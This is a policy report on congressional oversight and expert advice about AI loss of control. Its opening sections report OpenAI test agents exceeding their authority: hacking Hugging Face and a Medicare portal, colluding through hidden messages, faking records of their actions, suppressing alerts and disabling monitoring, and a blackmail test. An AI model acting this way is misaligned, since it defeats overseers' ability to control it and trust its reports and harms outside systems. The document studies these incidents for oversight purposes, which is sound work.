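On 10 August the House members wrote about "an AI agent" that hacked Hugging Face. On 26 August OpenAI and three outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both nonprofits, published reports on the attack. The reports showed that about 700 agents had taken part.

MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* summarizes METR's findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some looked for ways to hide what they had done. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained faked records of an agent's actions, though METR called the faking small-scale. Drawing on the reports, Casar added that agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and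 5 July, and that none of the agents had alerted a human.

The reports gave Congress a new kind of evidence, with dates and counts for something that agents had done outside a test environment. Earlier witnesses had offered forecasts and staged experiments, such as Anthropic's blackmail test. The reports also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, which was that the models were looking for the answers to their test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for information about how the scoring system worked. If Congress had questioned Altman in July, he would probably have given the first explanation in good faith.

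METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI and did not accept payment from the company. They concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July, did not see everything the models had written, and could not query the unreleased model involved in 95% of the attack activity. Their methods depend on agents leaving a record that people can read, and agents may stop leaving one. At Hawley's hearing in September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told senators that researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason in text that people could not fully understand.

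### What OpenAI answered

OpenAI replied to the House members on 31 August, a week late, and mostly referred them to published reports and a conference talk. Two days later, Casar (2026) called the reply "insufficient", listed the main gaps, and asked for full answers by 15 September.

| Subject of the question | OpenAI's answer, according to Casar |
|---|---|
| How often models had reached the internet from tests without permission | It mentioned earlier activities in May and June but did not count or describe them |
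| Reports of disconnected monitoring in earlier tests | No document confirmed or denied them |
| How OpenAI had rated the models' danger, and whether the required safeguards were in place | Not answered |
| The instructions and scoring that the models received | The reports described them but did not reproduce them |
| Whether OpenAI had told police or any government agency | It named none |
| Whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before it had guardrails | Not answered |

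Casar also complained that Anthropic had not fully answered most of his questions, including how often its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

Some of the missing information came out later through other channels. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November. According to his complaint, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* stresses that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The House members had requested a similar count in August, though the two may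 not cover exactly the same thing. OpenAI may have volunteered the figure, but Bonta, unlike Casar, could compel an answer. The Federal Trade Commission also sent civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The New York City Council used its subpoena power in October.

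Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two further disclosures that OpenAI made on its own and that Bonta cites in the lawsuit. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, which is relevant to the question about monitoring it had left unanswered in August. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

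### Hawley's inquiry

As a subcommittee chair, Hawley had more power than Casar. On 9 September he sent Altman 16 questions and a long request for documents, both due on 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He asked for a list of every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. Richard Blumenthal sent a separate letter the same day. He asked about earlier containment failures and the limits on outside investigators, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

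Hawley's main accusation was that OpenAI knew its agents were misbehaving and "let the evaluations continue anyway". International Business Times' *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (2026) reports his reasons. He wrote that OpenAI knew by May that agents were using unsanctioned message boards, and that its leaders approved restarting the tests in early July "without understanding what the agents were doing". METR did not determine when the company became aware of the problem, so Hawley had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account of this. His two claims also describe somewhat different failures, because restarting a test without understanding it is careless, but it is not the same as knowingly letting an attack continue. Messages between the security staff and the managers who approved the restart could show which failure occurred.

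OpenAI first responded publicly by saying it had already investigated extensively and published a detailed report, according to Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reported that Altman declined an invitation to testify at Hawley's hearing on 30 September. He was free to decline because he had not been subpoenaed. To issue a subpoena, Hawley would probably have needed the consent of the subcommittee's senior Democrat, Andy Kim. Kim might well have agreed, since he said at the hearing that he worried many incidents never become public.

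The hearing also took place a day before the documents were due, so senators had little chance to use them. They learned about the attack mainly from Chris Painter, the president of METR. He said OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the evaluation, and that the attack was "just an offshoot" of a more ambitious effort to cheat. Nobody from OpenAI was there to dispute this or explain the decision to restart.

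It is unclear whether OpenAI met Hawley's deadline. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) predicted that it would not, because OpenAI had answered the House late and only in part, and called the inquiry a mild concession to public anger. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the prediction is reasonable because Hawley had asked for far more than the House members had and had not yet compelled OpenAI to provide any of it.

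Altman discussed the attack publicly in November, at a New York Times conference. According to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), he said that OpenAI had moved a quarter of its product engineers to safety work, and that a member of the security team had told him they had never seen anything like it. Hawley's staff could ask for that message and interview its author. Altman also argued that developers can make AI safe only by exposing it to real conditions. That supports releasing products gradually, but it hardly explains the attack, because the model mainly responsible was never meant for release.

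### The Medicare breach

The Australian parliament's joint select committee on AI questioned Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, in Sydney on 6 October, less than two weeks after Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had declined to come, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. But Kwon was senior enough to speak for the company, and he began with an apology.

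The committee focused on OpenAI's delay in telling the government. The company's agent had entered the portal on 18 June, US time, and OpenAI found out in August. It didn't tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed an address that anyone could use to report security flaws. Kwon said that the company's response "was not good enough" and that it should have informed those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quoted his testimony that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reported a second reason he gave, that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so contacted their technical counterparts instead of ministers.

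On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and texts at the request of Senator Fatima Payman, so Australians could compare Kwon's testimony with the correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, four weeks before the email. Kwon's first reason would be more convincing if OpenAI could show what it learned in those weeks. His second reason is consistent with where the email was sent and with its offer to brief the agency's security teams.

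The documents also exposed delays by the government. The email went unnoticed for about 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach for nine days. A law that only required developers to report incidents faster would not fix these delays, because somebody in government also has to read the report and pass it on.

Perhaps most importantly, Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent the email. Australian investigators therefore depended on the company to tell them that there was anything to investigate. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age. The week before, the company had said it was reviewing about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents. Kwon also supported compulsory reporting, but even with that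 requirement, regulators would struggle to find an incident that the developer itself had missed.

### A comparison with Nvidia

In December 2026 Congress investigated how Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China. The inquiry was unrelated to loss of control, but it included steps missing from the OpenAI case. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions from the leaders of two House committees behind closed doors on Tuesday 1 December. The company's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified separately the next day. According to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), lawmakers said that Teter contradicted Huang and disclosed something Huang had left out: an executive at a company under investigation for smuggling had asked Huang for a job at Nvidia. WHDH reported that Huang confirmed the request at a public Senate hearing on Thursday.

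The public knows about the first two sessions mainly from what lawmakers told reporters, so it cannot check how serious the contradictions were. Even so, a fact omitted in private was admitted publicly only three days later, because the committees questioned two people who knew the same facts. The Senate committee also voted in advance to subpoena the commerce secretary if he failed to appear later that month. Hawley could have sought the same kind of conditional subpoena for Altman, and then questioned one of the managers who approved restarting the tests.

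### What the incidents prove

The two incidents show that AI agents exceeded their authority during tests and that OpenAI did not promptly notice or stop them. In the Hugging Face case, many agents also worked together, and some concealed what they had done. Because these events have already happened, a senator who calls the danger purely hypothetical is mistaken.

Some people see the incidents mainly as evidence of bad management. Bonta dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The public-interest groups that wrote to Congress also traced the attack to OpenAI's choices about the test. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails and given them a hacking exercise, so the attack was not very surprising. On this reading, better isolation and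 closer monitoring would have prevented the trouble, and OpenAI could eventually stop everything the agents did. Bonta has a reason to stress negligence, because he has to prove fault to win his case. No court has ruled on his claims.

Others see the incidents as a warning about control itself. Hobbhahn called them "our warning shots" and told senators that models are improving faster than the tools for monitoring them. The Medicare breach supports his view, because that agent's task was to research medical spending, which had nothing to do with hacking. Anthropic's models also broke into real systems, and OpenAI says every major AI lab has identified the same challenge, so the problem isn't confined to one company's management.

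These readings are largely compatible. Company carelessness is one of the likelier ways people could lose control of an AI system, and better monitoring would help whatever the cause. The readings differ over what happens as models improve. If bad management is the whole problem, competent developers can keep using the same precautions with more capable models. If Hobbhahn is right, precautions that would have worked in July may fail against the next generation. One incident isn't enough evidence to tell which will happen.

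Legislators also cannot use the incidents to calculate the probability of a lasting loss of control. OpenAI's review found more than 80 cases in billions of runs, but neither the count nor the rate is a reliable measure of that risk, because the total includes only cases that OpenAI found and because a single case could be enough if nobody could reverse it. A member who extrapolates from the rate of small escapes to the chance of a permanent one is assuming that the two have the same causes.

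Investigators could still learn more about loss of control by asking whether the agents resisted control, as well as whether they escaped. OpenAI's records should show whether the agents kept working after someone tried to stop them, and whether any tried to influence how the company trained or tested later models. The House members asked about both in August. Casar's list of unanswered questions included neither, but he did not claim it was complete.

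## Scientific advice from staff, agencies and expert panels

Scientific advisers work for the legislature, read studies that disagree with each other, and can answer more questions after a hearing, whereas a witness speaks for an employer, a cause or a personal view and leaves after a few hours. In June 2025, two House members asked Jack Clark about Anthropic's blackmail experiment, but neither found out how often the model resorted to blackmail. An adviser could have looked up the published results that afternoon, compared them with tests of other developers' models, and told the members what was still unknown.

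Congress used to have an agency for this work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), but closed it in 1995.

### How the Office of Technology Assessment worked

Congress created the OTA in 1972 because members felt outmatched by the executive branch's experts. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett had complained that committees relied on "the very scientists who will spend the money", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Members face a similar problem when they rely on developers for information about frontier models.

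A board of 12 legislators oversaw the OTA, with three members from each party in each chamber. A committee chair could request a study, including on behalf of the committee's senior minority member. The board could also start one, as could the director after consulting it.

The staff then defined the question, usually with help from contractors, and gathered evidence from outside experts and interested groups. Other experts reviewed the draft. The finished report set out several policies that Congress could adopt, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, but did not recommend one. A full study could take 18 months or more. The OTA produced about 750 publications in all, including shorter papers and memoranda. Congress limited the agency to 143 employees during the agency's last decade, though it also used many contractors.

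The New Republic's *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad* describes a study from 1980, when Congress was considering whether to require manufacturers to put chemical markers in explosives so that police could trace bombs. Manufacturers said the markers were expensive and wouldn't work. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) found that the markers could help police, but that there were real concerns about safety and cost. Congress eventually sided with the manufacturers, but it was able to check their claims against the OTA's findings.

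A later OTA study, on lie detectors, is more relevant to the debate about AI. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use polygraphs more widely to investigate leaks, and Congress temporarily blocked the expansion while it considered the evidence. The OTA concluded that the machine could register stress but could not reliably tell whether lying had caused it. Uuk and colleagues asked a similar question about experiments on AI deception.

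### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 election and wanted to cut spending, including Congress's own. The OTA cost about $22 million a year. Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for its budget, admitted that it had "done a good job." But he thought the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO, then called the General Accounting Office) and the National Academy of Sciences could do the same work.

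Some conservatives also thought the OTA was biased, mainly because of its work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned missile shield. In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised the OTA's quality controls but accused one of its divisions of trying to discredit the shield. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress, replied that the shield clearly would not work as claimed, and that the OTA had said so. The OTA's bipartisan board did not protect it from this dispute. An adviser on loss of control would face the same problem, because any clear answer about whether developers can control their models would help one side.

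The most common criticism, from supporters as well as opponents, was that the OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said its reports often arrived well after Congress had decided. Its defenders point out that the staff also gave briefings and informal advice during a study, and that some reports stayed useful for years. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, members of Congress cited a 1993 OTA report on biological weapons.

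This defense is weaker for AI because the abilities of frontier models change much faster than the facts about anthrax. An 18-month study that began in January 2025 would have appeared in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and much of its evidence would have come from older models.

### Attempts to revive it

Congress never repealed the law that created the OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a new board. The House approved $6 million in 2019, but the final budget left it out. In May 2025, 34 House Democrats asked for the same amount, according to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025).

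On 29 October 2026 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to revive it as the Congressional Office of Technology, joined by three other Democrats and one Republican, Jay Obernolte. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* describes changes that respond to the old complaints. Any member could ask for technical help without the board's approval, and the office would have to reply within 14 days. The board would try to balance the number of full studies each party requests, and would publish a yearly count. The office could also hire scientists from universities and companies for up to a year, with safeguards against conflicts of interest.

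FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* noted that Congress had about two months left to pass the bill, which specifies no funding. The latest request was still $6 million. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Zach Graves, who helped write a 2018 proposal for a new OTA, thinks an equivalent office would now cost closer to $100 million a year. If he is roughly right, an office with $6 million would struggle to answer hundreds of members within 14 days and have little time for deeper studies.

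Another approach is to strengthen the GAO. In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up, published a draft bill, the *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026). It would make the GAO's technology team permanent by law and provide $13.4 million a year for ten years. The team would recruit specialists in AI and other fields, and could give members of Congress classified briefings. The commission was still looking for sponsors. It also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026), which would create an office for a congressional science and technology adviser.

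The GAO says it already does the OTA's old job. Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told Duffany in 2025 that the GAO could "meet almost any congressional S&T need". Supporters of a separate office want one with its own budget and closer ties to members. The New Republic adds that Congress already gets plenty of advice about AI but can't tell which of it is true. This is a good reason to have more advisers, but they could work at the GAO as easily as at a new OTA. The case for a separate office would be stronger if members had asked the GAO to study loss of control and it had done the job badly.

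### The Government Accountability Office

The GAO has written technology assessments since 2002 (GAO, 2025). In 2019 it created a team for this work, the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. The team has grown from 49 people to more than 100, though the original plan was for 140.

*Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists the GAO's technology assessments since 2019, including those still under way. Eight of the 44 titles mention AI, on subjects such as drug development, medical diagnosis and the commercial development of generative AI, but none mentions loss of control. The GAO published a two-page explainer on AI agents in September 2025.

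Congress shares the blame for this gap, because at least 95% of the GAO's resources go to work that members request or the law requires. A committee chair can ask the GAO now, without waiting for Congress to revive the OTA, to assess whether developers can reliably shut down their agents.

The GAO as a whole received $811.9 million in fiscal 2026, enough for the equivalent of 3,353 full-time staff. In May, the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would cut the agency's funding by 24.6% in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026). When the House considered an even larger cut in 2025, Gene Dodaro, then head of the GAO, warned that he would have to stop all technical assistance to Congress and spend less on science and technology. That cut did not become law, but AI experts are hard to recruit for a team that might lose its funding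 the following year.

### The Congressional Research Service and committee staff

The Congressional Research Service received $136.1 million in fiscal 2026 and employs roughly 600 people, who cover every subject on which Congress legislates. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) wrote in *The OTA Legacy* that the Research Service provided rapid information, while the OTA provided deeper and more technical analysis. Many of the Research Service's answers are confidential memoranda, so outsiders can't tell how much it has told members about loss of control.

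In June 2026 the director of the Congressional Research Service (CRS), Karen Donfried, asked for another $1.6 million a year, partly to hire five data scientists and AI developers. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* explains that they would mainly help the service use AI in its own work. The service had tested six models on about 1,000 bills, and fewer than 3% of the summaries met its standards. The new staff might learn a lot about how models fail, but they would not be hired to advise Congress on whether developers can control them.

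Committee staff have more direct influence than either agency because they draft questions and write bills. In fiscal 2026, House committees other than Appropriations had about $185 million to cover every subject, and their Senate counterparts had $222.4 million. The number of staff had fallen by half in the House and by a fifth in the Senate since 1985, according to R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018). Staff also work for one party's leaders on the committee, so they can't easily judge neutrally between experts. A select committee on AI would have its own staff, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one.

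### Fellows and the people who pay them

TechCongress and the Horizon Fellowship place people with technical training in congressional offices, usually for about a year. A fellow can explain a new model to a senator on the day a developer announces it. But fellows write under the member's name, so the public seldom sees their advice, and they take much of what they have learned with them when they leave.

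In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation also funded research on catastrophic risks from AI. Critics feared the fellows would draw Congress's attention away from present harms and toward licensing rules that might protect the leading developers. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the program did not pursue particular policies or select applicants for their belief in long-term risks. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and other companies were helping to pay for another group of AI fellows in the Senate, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

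The funding alone doesn't show that anyone told a fellow what to write. But a foundation can influence Congress without giving instructions if it pays for many experts on one danger and few on others. Members can reduce this influence by disclosing who pays each fellow and by getting a second opinion from someone with a different funder.

They have few alternatives now. Samuel Hammond, who testified to the House in September 2025, told Transformer that aides come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI" and has given them no other direction. His organization also trains congressional staff, so he has an interest in pointing out the need. But the companies would otherwise supply the advice. Meta alone spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025, about twice what the biotechnology commission's bill would give the GAO's technology team each year. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise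 Institute, a think tank, generally approves of the fellowships but asked why Congress depends on outside money for experts it could hire itself.

### Advisers in the United Kingdom and Europe

The UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology has served both Houses since 1989. It writes short briefings, which outside experts review before publication. Select committees can also hire a specialist adviser, usually an academic, who works part-time on one inquiry and helps members choose witnesses and questions. These committees invite written evidence from anyone and publish most of it. American committees usually hear only from the witnesses they select, though others can send statements.

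This method collects a wide range of views, but the committee's conclusions are still political. In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. Its members weighed evidence before making these recommendations, but legislators should not cite them as a scientific finding that loss of control is likely.

Germany's parliament kept its equivalent of the OTA, and that office published a study of generative AI about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. This suggests such an office can work faster than the OTA's critics assumed.

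The scientific panel under the European Union's AI Act is in a stronger position than a British committee or the GAO because it has a way to get evidence they might never see. It consists of up to 60 experts who must be independent of AI developers. The panel can formally alert the European Commission that a general-purpose model may pose a serious risk, and the Commission can then demand information from the developer or have experts evaluate the model. But the panel advises the Commission and national regulators, so members of the European Parliament depend on what those bodies choose to share.

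### California's working group and the International AI Safety Report

A government can also appoint experts to write a single report. After vetoing an AI safety bill in September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment to suggest principles for regulating frontier models. The group published a draft in March 2025, took public comments, and finished the report in June.

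The final report said that evidence for concerns about loss of control had grown since the draft. It recommended more transparency, outside testing, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and California legislators drew on it for a law later that year. The study took nine months, which is fast for this kind of work. But Newsom, who had just vetoed a bill on the subject, chose the study's leaders, and they had no power to demand developers' private test results.

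The International AI Safety Report draws on a much larger group. Governments commissioned it after the AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 30 countries, along with international organizations, nominated experts to advise its authors. It describes the evidence without recommending policies. The February 2026 edition found that current systems showed early signs of some abilities relevant to loss of control, but that there was too little evidence to predict where these would lead. It also warned that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a developer might miss a dangerous ability before release.

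Legislators can use the report to check whether a witness's claim is widely accepted or unusual. But it came out five months before the Hugging Face attack, so they can't use it to judge whether the attack changed what is known about the risk. Shorter updates between editions help, but a senator still can't send in a question and expect an answer in two weeks.

### What government testing institutes can add

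The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute can test some models before developers release them. They can tell a legislator how an unreleased model behaved in a test that its developer did not design, such as whether it kept working after an order to stop or tried to hide what it had done. An adviser who relies on published research can't provide this information.

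CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that a House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Obernolte, thought the center would eventually need closer to $100 million. He said the "loss of control at OpenAI" that the company had disclosed that week made the work more urgent. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, agreed that CAISI could use more money because private companies pay testers far more. The British institute is exempt from the usual civil service pay limits for this reason.

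The institutes' access depends on developers' cooperation. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 asks developers to submit advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners" (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The review is voluntary and tied to release, so a developer could follow the order completely without submitting a model like the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, which was never meant for release.

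Unlike the GAO, both institutes work for the executive branch, which may have promised companies secrecy or may not want to publicize a problem. Months after the order, Schumer had to ask the White House how it assessed severe risks.

### Comparing the designs

The ratings below are judgments about how each design would serve a legislator with a question about loss of control.

| Design | Technical depth | Independence | Speed | Access to unreleased models |
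|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTA under the 1972 law | High | Bipartisan board, but Congress can cut its budget | Often 18 months or more for a full study | Only if a developer agrees or the board issues a subpoena |
| GAO technology team | Fairly high | Nonpartisan, but Congress can cut its budget | Quick for briefings, slow for full assessments | No general right |
| Congressional Research Service | Moderate | Nonpartisan | Fast | No |
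| Committee staff | Varies | Work for one party's leaders | Immediate | Only through the committee's requests and subpoenas |
| Fellows | High in their own field | Depends partly on the funder | Immediate | No |
| UK science office and select committees | Moderate, higher with a good adviser | Strong | Weeks for a briefing, months for an inquiry | No general right |
| EU scientific panel | High | Independent of developers, but serves regulators | Can send an alert at any time | Possible through the Commission |
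| California working group | High | Governor chose its leaders | Nine months | No |
| International AI Safety Report | High and very broad | Authors from many countries | About once a year, with updates | No |
| Government testing institutes | High for the models they test | Part of the executive branch | Potentially days or weeks | Yes, usually if the developer agrees |

The institutes have the best access, but they don't work for the legislature. Congress could address this by giving one of its own advisers the job of obtaining and explaining their results. The 1972 law already requires federal agencies to give the OTA information when it asks. The law also allows the OTA's board to subpoena documents and witnesses by majority vote, and doesn't limit subpoenas to government records. It prohibits the OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so the OTA would still need CAISI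 or outside researchers to do the testing.

A revived office could use these powers to ask CAISI how a model behaved in every run, including the failed ones, and then explain the results to members. Some of its staff would need security clearances, and the executive branch might resist sharing classified tests. If a developer had never submitted the model to CAISI, the office could ask the board to subpoena the company's records. A contested subpoena would pass only if at least one board member broke with their party.

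## Studies of who is heard and whether lawmakers learn from it

Political scientists have studied whether lawmakers learn from testimony and advice, using formal models, records of hundreds of thousands of witnesses, counts of citations, and experiments on sitting legislators. Most of this evidence comes from subjects other than AI. The largest dataset on witnesses ends in 2018, and the most informative experiment was about bills for military veterans.

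### Why committees hold hearings

*Information and Congressional Hearings* (Diermeier and Feddersen, 1998) suggests that committees hold hearings to inform the rest of the chamber, which has to vote on their bills. This could explain why they hold hearings even though their own members often don't seem persuaded by the witnesses. In the paper's model, even a committee with extreme views can inform the chamber, as long as hearings are costly and provide some information themselves.

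In an invented example, a committee wants to pass a law against every proposed AI danger, real or not. It considers 300 dangers, of which 100 are real. The committee can find out which are real, but the full chamber can't, and the chamber wants a law only if the danger is at least 50% likely to be real. Passing a law is worth 1 to the committee, and holding a hearing takes time and effort that offset 0.3 of that value.

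1. If the committee just announces that a danger is real, the floor learns nothing, because the committee would say so every time. Only one danger in three is real, so the floor rejects every bill.
2. The committee can't fully control how a hearing goes. If the danger is real, the witnesses are convincing 80% of the time. If not, they are convincing 20% of the time.
3. The committee therefore holds hearings on all 100 real dangers. It also bluffs by holding hearings on 25 of the 200 false ones.
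4. Of these 125 hearings, 100 are about real dangers. The decision to hold a hearing thus raises the probability that the danger is real from 33% to 80% before anyone has testified.
5. After a convincing hearing the probability is 94% (80 real dangers and 5 false ones), so the floor passes the law. After an unconvincing one it is 50% (20 of each), and the floor passes one bill in eight.

The committee has no reason to bluff more or less often, because a bill about a false danger has a 30% chance of becoming law after a hearing, which is just enough to offset the cost. If the committee bluffed more, the floor would reject every bill after an unconvincing hearing, and bluffing would no longer be worth the cost. If it bluffed less, the floor would pass a bill after any hearing, and the committee would want to bluff every time.

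If a hearing cost the committee less than 0.2, the committee would hold all 300, and the floor would learn nothing from the decision to hold one. This is a problem for hearings on AI, because one with a famous executive puts the committee's chair on television and may be worth holding for that alone. The example also assumes that the committee can find out which dangers are real and that witnesses are more convincing when they are right. Neither assumption is certain to hold for loss of control, where experts disagree and a good speaker may be persuasive whether right or wrong.

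Diermeier and Feddersen also found that being able to hold hearings gives extreme committees a reason to become experts. Earlier, Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987), in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*, had argued that a chamber can use committees to efficiently get information that takes resources to acquire. *A signaling theory of congressional oversight* offers a rival theory, in which a hearing shows a federal agency that the committee is determined enough to pass a bill overruling the agency. A hearing on AI could send developers a similar message, which might change what they do even if no senator learned anything.

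### Grandstanding

These models mostly treat a committee as a single person. Park's *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* instead has a chair who picks two witnesses and a minority member who picks one. They can choose advocates, who always support one side, or neutral experts, who are right 80% of the time. The final decision-maker knows which witnesses are advocates and ignores them.

With no neutral expert, the decision has a 50% chance of being correct. One neutral expert raises that chance to 80%. A second leaves it at 80% overall, because it falls back to 50% when the two disagree. A third raises it to 89.6%, because the majority of three is right more often than any one of them.

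Members also get a political reward, *q*, for each advocate they invite, and they disagree about policy to a degree *d* between 0 and 1. If the decision-maker is unbiased, both members invite only advocates when

*q* ≥ 0.3 × (1 − *d*/2).

The hearing becomes purely for show once the reward reaches 0.3 if the members want the same thing, or 0.15 if they disagree completely. All three witnesses are neutral experts only if the reward is at most 0.048 × (1 − *d*/2).

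Less obviously, the model also implies that the minority has more reason to call a neutral expert when the decision-maker leans moderately toward the majority, because only good evidence could change the outcome. If the decision-maker is too biased to listen, both members go back to grandstanding. Park tested the model on students and reports that polarization can make hearings less informative, although a moderate amount makes some of them more informative. Park expects politicians to fit the model better than students because they are more practiced at political calculation, which may be true, but the experiment tested only students.

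Members at an AI hearing are worse off than the decision-maker in Park's model because they don't know which witnesses are neutral or how often each one is right. Three experts are also less useful than in the model if one repeats another, as Samuel Hammond did when he cited Jack Clark's forecast.

### Who testifies

Ban, Park and You collected the names and employers of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 congressional hearings from 1960 to 2018 for *How Are Politicians Informed*. Federal officials were the largest group, at 25%. Companies, trade associations and farm groups together made up 17%, and state and local governments almost 11%. Think tanks and universities made up only 8.5%, though their share grew over time. The total number of witnesses has fallen to about a fifth of its peak in the late 1970s.

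Ban and colleagues also measured how much analytical information witnesses gave, meaning claims about a policy that someone could in principle prove false. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they calculated the share of each witness's words that came from a list of terms associated with analysis. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, while people from religious groups and citizens without an organization scored lowest. The gap between officials and ordinary citizens was about 32 words in an average testimony of 1,923.

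The measure scores how witnesses talk, not whether they are right, so a confident forecast of superintelligence would probably score well even if it were wrong, and a nurse's accurate story about a bad diagnosis might score badly. It is more useful for comparing large groups of witnesses than for deciding whom to believe.

The choice of witnesses depends partly on the purpose of the hearing. Committees invited more officials and researchers to hearings that weren't about a specific bill. When members were considering a bill, they invited more unions, trade associations and membership groups, which could tell them who would support or oppose it. A scientist therefore has a better chance of being heard before a bill exists, because members debating a bill's text may care more about who would oppose it.

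When the president's party did not control Congress, committees invited relatively fewer federal officials to hearings on legislation and more people from think tanks and universities. In a separate paper on agency witnesses, Ban, Park and You (2022) concluded that divided government was the main influence on how much information Congress and the agencies exchanged. Partisan incentives are the central theme of their book, which *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025) introduces for general readers.

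In 2027, Democrats will control Congress under a Republican president. If committees follow the old pattern, they will replace some witnesses from CAISI, the government's testing center, with professors and think-tank staff who have not tested an unreleased model. That would be a loss, because CAISI's officials are among the few people outside the developers who may have done so. Committees could still call these officials to oversight hearings.

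Ban and colleagues compared committees before and after Congress closed its own science office, the Office of Technology Assessment, in 1995. They found that the committees that had relied most on information from inside Congress invited far fewer technical and scientific witnesses after the closure. A likely reason is that members need some expertise to know which experts to invite. Republicans made other cuts in 1995, including to the number of subcommittees, so the closure may not explain the whole drop. Still, the finding is a good argument for in-house advisers, because it suggests they help members find outside scientists and don't just replace them.

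### Whether the questioning is any good

Lewallen, Theriault and Jones (2021) studied nearly 22,000 hearings from 1971 to 2010 and found that committees had become much worse at getting good information on some issues, but that other issues were far less affected. An average for Congress as a whole is therefore a poor guide to how well committees get information on AI.

Hostile questions may do less damage than people think. In *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, Eldes, Fong and Lowande had congressional staff judge how confrontational and how informative exchanges between legislators and witnesses were. Members of the president's party were gentler with witnesses from the executive branch, but they revealed no more or less information than their colleagues. So when Josh Hawley berates an AI executive, the tone alone is no reason to think the session is useless. Unlike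 a federal agency, though, a developer can refuse the next invitation unless the committee issues a subpoena.

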